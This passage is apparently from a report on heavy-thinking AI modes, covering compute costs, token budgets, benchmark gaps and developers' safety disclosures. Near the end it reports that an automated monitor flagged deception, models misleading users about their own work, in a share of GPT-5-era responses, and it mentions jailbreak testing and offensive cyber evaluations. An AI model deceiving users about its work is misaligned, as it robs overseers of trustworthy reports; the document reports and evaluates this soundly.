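A logarithmic axis is still a reasonable choice, because on a linear one readers could hardly see the settings at the low end, which most people use. Printing the amounts on the axis and testing rival systems over overlapping ranges would fix these problems.

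### Tokens, money or time

The o3-preview test also shows how much depends on the unit. OpenAI asked ARC Prize to run the model with 6 attempts per puzzle and again with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles kept off the public internet:

| Per puzzle | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% | 11.8 points |
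| Tokens | 335,000 | 57 million | 170 times |
| Cost | $26 | $4,560 | 175 times |
| Time | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 11 times |

ARC Prize tested a version of o3 at two compute settings and put the higher setting's compute at 172 times the lower's. The average attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Because both settings used the same weights, this is a clean measurement of the gap between them, although OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one tested.

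Elapsed time does not reflect most of that compute, because parallel attempts add little to the wait. It also varies with how busy the developer's servers are, but it is still what matters to a person waiting for an answer.

Tokens are a good unit for comparing runs of the same model, but they are misleading across models because larger models use more computation per token. Some evaluators' token limits cover only the text a model writes, while others also include everything it reads. Under the second kind of limit, an agent that rereads a long conversation at every step can use up millions of tokens.

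Measuring the gap in dollars accounts for differences in model size and shows what buyers care about, but prices change after the test. Willison, in *101 posts tagged "llm-reasoning"*, recorded a launch cost of $6,677 for a six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's page now lists the same run at $66,772. The run used 111 million tokens, so the price per million rose from about $60 to about $600, which was the rate for o1-pro. The other three runs on the page work out at $80 per million, the rate for o3-pro, so ARC Prize seems to have missed the six-attempt run when it last updated its prices. As a result, the heavy setting appears to cost only 11 times as much as the light, six-attempt setting on the public puzzles, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

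ARC Prize has also repriced the 100-puzzle run. It listed the six-attempt setting at $200 per puzzle in mid-2025 and lists it at $26 today. A chart with a cost axis therefore needs to give the date of its prices, and preferably the token counts, so that readers can recalculate the costs.

### How ARC Prize reports cost

ARC Prize has listed cost beside each score since the o3-preview test. Its charts plot score against cost and join the points for one model at different reasoning levels. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. The testing policy specifies retail prices because outsiders can't see a developer's own costs. It also specifies a single run at each setting, so a small difference between two settings could be luck.

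ARC Prize also runs a competition with a fixed compute budget. The leaderboard gives a limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Entrants in the same year can't outspend one another, so the ranking comes close to measuring gaps at equal cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the second version of the puzzles was 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts this year's winner at 91.25%.

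The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the score and total cost at several effort levels. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, its word for scaffolds. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

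| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

Astra used fewer tokens overall at the higher effort settings because it finished the games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests. Treating effort level as a measure of compute would therefore have reversed this curve.

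The harness made a bigger difference than the effort level. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retain reasoning and condense the conversation.

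The choice of harness matters for every gap defined above. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had published that comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

Scores close to 100% cause a different problem. All the adapter results in the table are within two points of each other, so they can't show whether more effort makes Astra more capable, only whether it makes it cheaper to run. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal.

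### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures performance against the number of tokens a model can use. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the token budget step by step on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care. At each budget, it tracked the overall success rate, how consistently a model solved a task, how many tokens the model needed, and the hardest tasks it could solve.

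The clearest results come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into software to find a hidden string of text. Around 8% of these tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On public benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% in software engineering. The gain was about 22% in mathematics and academic questions, though one of the budgets there stopped at 5 million.

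AISI also converts scores into a time horizon, the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. To find it, AISI estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's results. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The same increase in tokens raised one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

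The budget also changes how fast the field appears to be moving. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests at 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens. An increase of that size would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, but this figure is only illustrative because the two estimates cover different periods. The trend is steeper because newer models benefit more from a large budget than older ones do, and tests with a small budget leave out much of that improvement.

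Part of the explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. For each one it plotted the time a person would need against the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

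A model needs five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

In AISI's illustration of the law, token use rises faster with task length than it does in the formula. The illustration gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Under the formula, an hour-long task should need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is too small an increase to get from thousands to millions. The fitted exponent is a safer guide than the illustration. The plot also leaves out tasks that no agent has solved, which may need far more tokens.

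The formula also suggests that the token budget was only one reason these models failed long tasks. If it had been the only one, twenty times as many tokens should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, but the horizon grew about sevenfold. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI has tested the link with human time only in cybersecurity and software engineering, and much of the detailed work behind it is still unpublished.

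### The benchmark experiments in detail

McFadyen and colleagues all work at AISI, so their paper, which gives the technical account of the benchmark part of this research, is not independent confirmation. The time-horizon results appear only in AISI's article.

The paper covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but not every model was tested on every benchmark. The main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus model and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 family on five benchmarks, using up to 100 tasks from each. The paper also uses existing data from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five. All the models date from April 2025 to April 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken even the most recent of them.

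Each agent in the main experiment could use 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In half the runs, the software showed the agent whether each answer was right or, for health questions, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Every model attempted every task five times under each condition.

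The researchers measured how much each benchmark's usual budget leaves out. Where published budgets vary, they used the highest one as the starting point. The last column here gives the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
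| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | About 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | About 0.1 points |

The paper concludes that models have little room to improve on either software benchmark, TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro, beyond the usual budgets. That conclusion is too strong for TerminalBench. The budget there rose by only 37%, and scores rose over that range almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. By the paper's own test for a flat curve, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 12 problems, each worth about eight points.

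AISI's article reports a gain of about 25% in software engineering, while the paper reports about one point or less, because the article measures from a different starting point, 1 million tokens. TerminalBench's leaderboard limits time instead of tokens. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Of the 61 published sources the researchers checked for such limits, 42 gave no token budget.

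The result also depends on how the token budget is divided. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did better with a single long run. A heavy-thinking mode built on parallel attempts could therefore appear to help much more on one benchmark than on another, even with the same token budget.

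HealthBench had the largest gain from ten runs, from 50.1% to 78.4%, but some of it may come from scoring errors. A model marks the answers, and its marks differ widely from those of stronger models, higher about as often as lower. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average. But the ten-run score needs only the best run to pass, so generous marks raise it more than harsh marks lower it.

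### Are the curves affordable and realistic?

Capability curves are expensive to produce. Astra's four results in the standard harness cost about $152,000, and each run exceeded ARC Prize's own limit of $10,000. Few universities could pay that for one model on one benchmark, and money spent on testing extra budget levels can't be spent on repeating runs to check for luck.

Testing costs less when evaluators vary a token limit instead of an effort level, because one set of long runs supplies every point on the curve below the limit. McFadyen and colleagues list earlier test set-ups with a cost limit of $60 for capture-the-flag tasks and about $80 for The Last Ones. If those are amounts per run, five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost at most about $21,000, and five attempts at The Last Ones about $400. A government institute or a developer could afford that. AISI is also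 trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks. Until those methods work, a smaller group can at least state its budget and whether the score was still rising when testing stopped.

Another objection is that the test conditions are unrealistic. A person asking for advice wants one answer and can't mark hundreds of attempts right or wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Much of the improvement therefore depends on feedback that most users couldn't give.

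The runs without feedback address only part of this objection. The researchers gave the agent credit if any of its answers was right, as if it could always pick the right one, even though it didn't know which one that was. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, using a model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

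How much to discount these scores depends on whether the user could also check the answers. A programmer can run automatic tests, and an attacker knows whether a break-in has worked, so allowing repeated attempts with feedback is close to how either would use a model in practice. For medical questions or expert advice, the score for a single final answer is a better guide.

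## How large the gap is on different kinds of task

In published results, heavy-thinking modes lead standard models by between half a percentage point and 67 points. The largest leads come from comparisons between models of different generations. The few available comparisons within a single generation show gaps of roughly 4 to 15 points.

### Deep Think against two generations of Gemini

Google updated its Deep Think mode in February 2026. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares it with Gemini 3 Pro at high thinking. On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC Prize's puzzles, Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 81.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.3%.

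The same page describes Deep Think as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, published a week after the Deep Think update, calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind that update. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’*. So the new base model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think, and the heavy-thinking mode accounts for the other 7.5.

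The gap divides differently between base model and mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% and Deep Think 48.4%. Briefly's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving* reports 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the change of base model accounts for about 7 of the 11 points and the mode for 4.

Google's table has no olympiad score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody can split the 67-point gap in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the olympiad score is an average over four runs at six problems, which makes each problem worth about 17 points. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is not a heavy-thinking mode, scored 71.4% on the same problems. Much of the gap therefore reflects Gemini 3 Pro's low score.

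The same gain in points also removes a larger share of the errors when the starting score is higher. Deep Think removed about a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7% of its errors on Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern was similar for the previous pair of models. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, published at the Gemini 3 launch in November 2025, reports that the first Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. It made a fifth fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 and 6% fewer on Humanity's Last Exam.

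### OpenAI's Pro versions

Researchers outside OpenAI have compared GPT-5.4 Pro with other models. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on 820 new problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one problem, a historian asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States had no ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. Each model had its developer's default tools, and five AI judges graded the answers.

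The researchers, who work at Meta, turned the marks into one ability score per model. Leaving out a correction for lenient and harsh judges, the formula is

log(score / (1 − score)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a describes how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones. Ability is in logits, the unit of the left-hand side. On a problem where a is 1 and one model averages 50%, a model with 0.4 logits more ability should average about 60%.

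| Effort level | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.596 | Not listed | |
| Medium | 1.045 | 1.550 | 0.505 |
| High | 1.214 | 1.619 | 0.405 |
| Extra high | 1.227 | 1.631 | 0.404 |

The last effort step added only 0.012 logits to Pro, well inside the margin of error of about 0.05, and 0.013 to the standard model, GPT-5.4. More effort had stopped helping either version, yet Pro at medium effort was still 0.32 logits ahead of GPT-5.4 at extra high. But raising GPT-5.4 from low to extra high effort added 0.63 logits, more than switching to Pro did at any effort level.

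Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, found a similar split on a very different test. They gave AI agents 205 simple requests on a simulated iPhone, each with a requirement that the user hadn't mentioned. In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. The agent has to connect the AirPods, but it should also switch the sound to mono and centre the left-right balance, or one person will hear half the recording or hear it too quietly. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement.

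GPT-5.2 passed 33.7% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2-pro passed 48.3%, a difference of 30 scenarios. With the effort level raised to high, GPT-5.2 passed three more scenarios and Pro passed two fewer. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested six models at both settings, and in total the models passed six fewer scenarios out of 1,230 at high effort.

The gap is harder to judge for OpenAI's newest generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces Astra Pro for the more expensive plans but gives results only for Astra, at whichever effort level scored highest. Comparing Astra's effort levels does show what more thinking does with the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 43 points at low effort on the testing company's combined index, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and extra high, and 57 at max. Nine of the 14 points gained came from the step from low to medium. Artificial Analysis also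 reports that going from low to max raised the cost per task from $1.42 to $6.24 and the time from 3.6 to 22.2 minutes.

Astra without Pro, a newer standard model, outscores one older heavy-thinking mode on puzzles but does not outscore two others on an exam. It scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, ten points above the February version of Deep Think. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scores 57.2%. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the same score for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, although the tools may have differed.

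The table lists the pairs that come from one generation. All of these models have successors, so the table is better evidence of where the gap arises than of what a subscriber would get today.

| Test | Standard model | Heavy version | Tools | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% | None listed | February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 44.4% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 48.4% | None | February 2026 |
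| GIM | GPT-5.4, extra high: 1.227 logits | GPT-5.4 Pro, extra high: 1.631 logits | Developer's defaults | August 2026 |
| Implicit Intelligence | GPT-5.2: 33.7% | GPT-5.2-pro: 48.3% | Actions on a simulated phone | 2026 |

### Why some tasks gain more than others

Extra attempts help only if one of them reaches a better answer and the system identifies it. An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so a model can test a possible rule on those before answering. If an obscure fact isn't in the weights and the model can't search, no number of attempts will produce it. Ten drafts of a speech may include a better one, but the model has no test to identify it. When a user leaves a requirement unstated, the model may have no sign that there is anything to check.

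The GIM results by type of problem mostly fit this account. Patel and colleagues measured how much each step up in effort added, averaged over the models tested at several levels. Going from medium to high effort added 0.26 logits on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial problems. The five judges also agreed most about quantitative answers and least about problems whose answers must satisfy many constraints. If judges with a marking guide disagree about whether an answer is good, a model without one will have trouble choosing among its own drafts.

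Constraint problems fit the account less well. They gained the least of any type on the first step, from low to medium, at 0.17 logits, but gained 0.21 on the second, nearly as much as quantitative reasoning. Spatial problems did the reverse, with the largest gain on the first step, 0.42, and one of the smallest on the second. The account explains the gains on the second step better than those on the first.

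Extra reasoning doesn't seem to fix errors in reading images either. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Deep Think scored 81.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 81.0%, even though Deep Think also had a newer base model. A model that misreads a chart reasons from the wrong numbers however long it thinks. On GIM, extra effort raised scores more on text-only problems than on those with images or documents.

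*Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives another example of missing knowledge. Several of Deep Think's references to the mathematical literature were wrong. Some of the sources didn't exist, and others didn't contain the result Deep Think attributed to them. Deep Think could have looked them up with web search. The model was superseded long ago, but its errors show that heavy thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will check its sources, even when it can.

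The clearest case of a model lacking context comes from a company that sells security models. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) had a small model rank security alerts by urgency so that people could review the top quarter. The model saw only each alert's type and a rough count of how often it had occurred. Its top quarter included 4.8% of the alerts linked to real attacks without thinking and 6.2% with thinking. Ranking the alerts by how often they occurred caught 42.4%.

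### Cases that don't fit

Extra thinking barely helped on hacking exercises in one of Mayoral-Vilches' experiments, although they have definite right answers and so ought to benefit from it. The experiment used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that its creators also split into 171 guided subtasks. alias3-max, the largest model from Mayoral-Vilches' company, solved 97 subtasks with thinking at maximum effort and 96 with thinking off. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 both ways.

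The test's limits are the most likely reason. Each agent had one attempt per subtask and only five steps in which to run commands and read the results. An agent that has run out of steps can't open another file, however long it thinks. The UK AI Security Institute found large gains on similar exercises, but it let agents use tens of millions of tokens, enough for many more commands. Claude Opus 5.5, a generally much stronger model, solved only 29.2% of the subtasks in the five-step test, which suggests that something other than reasoning was holding scores down. Claude may also have refused some of the requests.

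So the explanation applies only when the system can check an answer while it is still working, not whenever one could be checked in principle.

The difference of one task in 171 is imprecise because Mayoral-Vilches ran each setting only once. If the two runs were independent, chance alone could shift the difference by about ten percentage points either way. Using the same subtasks in both runs narrows that range, but the totals aren't enough to calculate by how much. The same data also hint at a gain, since alias3-max completed 17 of the 40 full challenges with thinking and 13 without. Thinking therefore changed which subtasks it solved, even though the total stayed about the same. Mistral Large 4 completed 14 challenges in both settings.

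GPT-5.2-pro is an exception in the opposite direction because it passed 30 more scenarios with unstated requirements than GPT-5.2 did, although extra computation should help little with such requirements. The category that depends most directly on inferring what the user wants from the situation accounted for 19 of the 30. Pro also gained five scenarios each on avoiding irreversible harm and on privacy, and one on accessibility.

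The way the agents failed may explain this. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter read 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found the missing information. The agent often didn't look for it. In 71% of the scenarios that involved captions or other accessibility settings for media, agents skipped a preview that would have shown whether their change worked. In the AirPods scenario, 89% of models switched on mono sound and only 11% centred the balance.

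A longer line of reasoning can repeat an oversight. Separate attempts might avoid it, because one may include the balance setting, and a model that reads all the attempts can identify that idea as sensible. That would explain why Pro helped when higher effort did not. But this is a guess about how GPT-5.2-pro works, and different training could have produced the same scores.

"Unstated context" therefore covers both information the model could get with one action, as in the phone scenarios, and information it had no way to get, as in the alert-ranking test.

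### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Some models score worse with extra thinking because they run out of tokens before answering. Mayoral-Vilches asked a small model, alias3-micro, 478 questions about malware reports. With short answers in a fixed format, it got 99 right. With up to 1,536 tokens of thinking, it got only 20 right, because just 51 of its responses contained a usable answer. A third version kept the same thinking limit but requested the final answer separately, and the model got 123 right.

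In another test, the model had to answer 84 questions about seven security incidents by searching a database. With all the records available, thinking raised correct answers from 26 to 30, even though the model gave a usable final answer to only 34 questions. When the researchers removed the tables of security alerts, the model had to search more. Thinking then cut correct answers from ten to five, and the model gave a usable final answer to only eight questions.

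Commercial systems have a milder form of this problem. GPT-5.4's average mark on GIM fell from 62.0% at high effort to 61.6% at extra high, because more requests timed out or came back incomplete. Patel and colleagues treat those requests as missing data, so the model's ability score still rises. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but a user who waits and gets no answer would count it as a failure.

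Overthinking in the stricter sense means reaching a good answer and then abandoning it. This happened in both the PaLM 2 revision experiment and the HealthBench runs described earlier. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest it as one possible reason GPT-5 passed seven fewer scenarios at high effort. But their margin of error for a single GPT-5 score is about 14 scenarios, so the drop may be due to chance.

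The average scores of recent models show little sign of harm from more thinking. Patel and colleagues tested 11 models at several thinking levels, and none of the models' ability scores fell as the level rose. GPT-6 Astra's index score also never fell between low effort and max. Scores on particular tasks can still fall when the average doesn't, and OpenAI warns that higher effort doesn't always give a better result. For current models, the documented drawbacks of too much thinking are mostly longer waits, higher bills and the occasional failed request.

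### How much of the gap comes from extra compute

None of the four pairs in the table isolates compute completely, and the likely alternatives differ from one to the next.

*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* calls the February version of Gemini 3 Deep Think "a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro", which would mean the same weights with different settings. Google says only that the mode is built on that model, and it gave the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think additional training. If it did so again, extra compute explains only part of Deep Think's lead over 3.1 Pro, which is 7.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

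Deep Think performs better with more compute. Google DeepMind (2026) charted olympiad-level scores against test-time compute for the July 2025 and January 2026 versions of the mode, and both curves rise steadily. The January version scores higher than the July one at every amount of compute shown, so a better model or method also helped. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from the same company, did better still with less compute. The chart thus contains evidence for all three causes: more compute, a better underlying system and better software around it.

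If GPT-5.4 Pro is still the ordinary reasoning model with parallel compute, as GPT-5 Pro was, then its 0.40-logit lead probably comes mostly from compute and the method of combining attempts. The main doubt is whether the Pro and ordinary versions had the same tools by default.

The way Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built their test may have widened the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-pro. A model drafted each scenario, and the software kept revising it until the AI agent trying it failed. The researchers then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Their list of screening models includes GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.2-pro. Choosing scenarios because a model fails them lowers that model's score, but not the score of a model left out of the screening. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 was also on the list and passed 44.9% of the scenarios. GPT-5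 beat its successor, GPT-5.2, by 11 points, so ordinary changes in training can shift scores on this test almost as much as the step to Pro did.

**GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT.** The change of model could matter more than the extra thinking, because Pro uses Astra while the lower levels use GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's launch tables compare Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, both outside Pro mode. Astra led by 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science, about 15 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and one on BrowseComp, a web research test. ChatGPT users probably see a smaller difference, because GPT-6 Sol is newer. But even without Pro mode, the first two leads are at least as large as any same-generation gap in the table.

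Tools can narrow a gap as well as create one. When Google allowed web search and code on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points and Deep Think gained 5.0, so the gap between them fell from 10.9 points to 7.6. This may be because search supplied some facts that neither model could reach by reasoning. Outside testers can't always separate the effect of tools from that of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had no API, so Epoch AI had to test it through Google's consumer app, where the model could search the web and run code.

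Better software around a standard model can close a gap entirely. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve an open research problem about hypergraphs in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. Once testers had a general-purpose scaffold in place, GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it too.

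## What developers have published about heavy-thinking modes

OpenAI, Google and xAI have each published at least one safety document that covers a heavy-thinking mode, but the coverage changes from one release to the next. The gaps are of five types, and one release can have several of them:

- No document: the developer sells the mode, but no system card or model card covers it.
- Late document: the card comes out after customers have started using the mode.
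- Proxy testing: the developer tests the standard model and lets the results stand for the heavy-thinking mode.
- Vague description: readers can't find out how many attempts or agents the mode uses, or what selects the answer.
- Missing compute: the developer publishes a score without the tokens, attempts or money behind it.

A model card published on launch day may contain no tests of the heavy-thinking mode, while a late one may be thorough. Disclosing proxy testing is better than saying nothing, even if the proxy is a poor one, because outsiders then know what evidence they have and can dispute the decision to use it.

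### OpenAI from o3-pro to GPT-5.4

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without its own system card. It referred readers to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. Some critics replied that a system card should describe more than the model, and that a company that skips a full assessment because it expects similar results should say so. Others wanted o3-pro on the same charts as o3, since the extra computation had presumably changed some scores.

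Two months later, OpenAI explained its reasoning in the GPT-5 card. Because gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, OpenAI considered the standard version's safety results "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests on Pro. Besides dangerous capabilities, those tests measured how often gpt-5-thinking made factual errors or misled users about its own work, and how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) worked. In a large set of realistic conversations, for example, an automated monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's, but Pro subscribers had no such figure for Pro.

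OpenAI made an exception for biology and also ran its biological tests on Pro, because parallel compute can raise some scores. The five tests covered knowledge of how to make a biological threat and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, defines High biological capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI judged gpt-5-thinking to be close to that level and treated it as High as a precaution, with or without parallel compute.

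OpenAI does not discuss Pro separately in its written commentary on the results. It names ChatGPT agent as the top performer on one test, o3 on another and gpt-5-thinking on a third. If those rankings include Pro, the extra compute did not put it first on any of the three. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran its own tests for the card, but its results cover gpt-5-thinking and a version without the usual refusals, not Pro.

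For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested only the standard models. It counted a hacking exercise as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@12. This resembles a parallel mode whose selector always picks a successful attempt if there is one. Pro's selector is probably less reliable, though OpenAI has not described it.

GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had no card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, introduces GPT-5.2 and names two versions, Instant and Thinking. It describes the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI had combined its earlier argument about proxies with a separate check of Pro in biology, and it did not say whether it had repeated that check. On a generous reading, the argument itself could still apply, since OpenAI presented the document as an update to the GPT-5 card.

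In the simulated iPhone test described earlier, GPT-5.2-pro did better than GPT-5.2 on privacy and on avoiding irreversible harm. The heavy version therefore did not always behave like the standard one on matters that system cards normally cover.

The gap was more serious for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated it as High in biology. The heavy version was later the first model to solve the open hypergraph problem. OpenAI was therefore selling a stronger version of a model it already treated as High in two areas. It had published neither safety tests of that version nor a statement that the standard model's results also covered it.

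This gap is easy to miss because a GPT-5.4 card does exist. Only the word "Thinking" in its title indicates that the card leaves out Pro. OpenAI updated the card's section on monitoring the model's reasoning on 24 April 2026, but did not add Pro.

### OpenAI's policy since GPT-5.5

In its introduction to the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute, which confirms that Pro still worked this way eight months after GPT-5. OpenAI said it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

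This was clear progress because readers now knew OpenAI's default and its reason for making exceptions, and the exceptions could apply to any area of risk, not only biology. On 24 April OpenAI added information about safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. But the policy, as worded in the introduction, has no numerical trigger, such as a certain gain on a hacking test, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applies it consistently.

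OpenAI did not repeat the policy for its next family of models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers Sol, Terra and Luna but mentions neither Pro nor ultra, the setting that uses several agents. It does give far more information about compute, with curves across effort levels where earlier cards often had a single score. For a virology test, OpenAI also estimated waiting time and API cost by simulating how its models behave in production.

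The card has similar detail for ExploitGym, a set of 869 known software flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of output tokens, with separate results for two-hour and six-hour limits.

OpenAI also tested Sol in a setup that was probably heavier than any of its chat products. OpenAI's framework reserves its Critical cybersecurity level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. To check whether Sol had reached that level, OpenAI used VulnLMP, an internal test in which an agent can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel against widely used software, including browsers. Some of these efforts lasted several days. Sol found credible memory flaws and gained partial control over some of them, but did not produce a complete working attack.

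OpenAI says these runs used high test-time compute but doesn't give the number of tokens, attempts or agents. Readers therefore have evidence that Sol fell short of Critical even with a lot of computation, but they can't compare that amount with what Pro or ultra uses, or tell whether more days would have helped.

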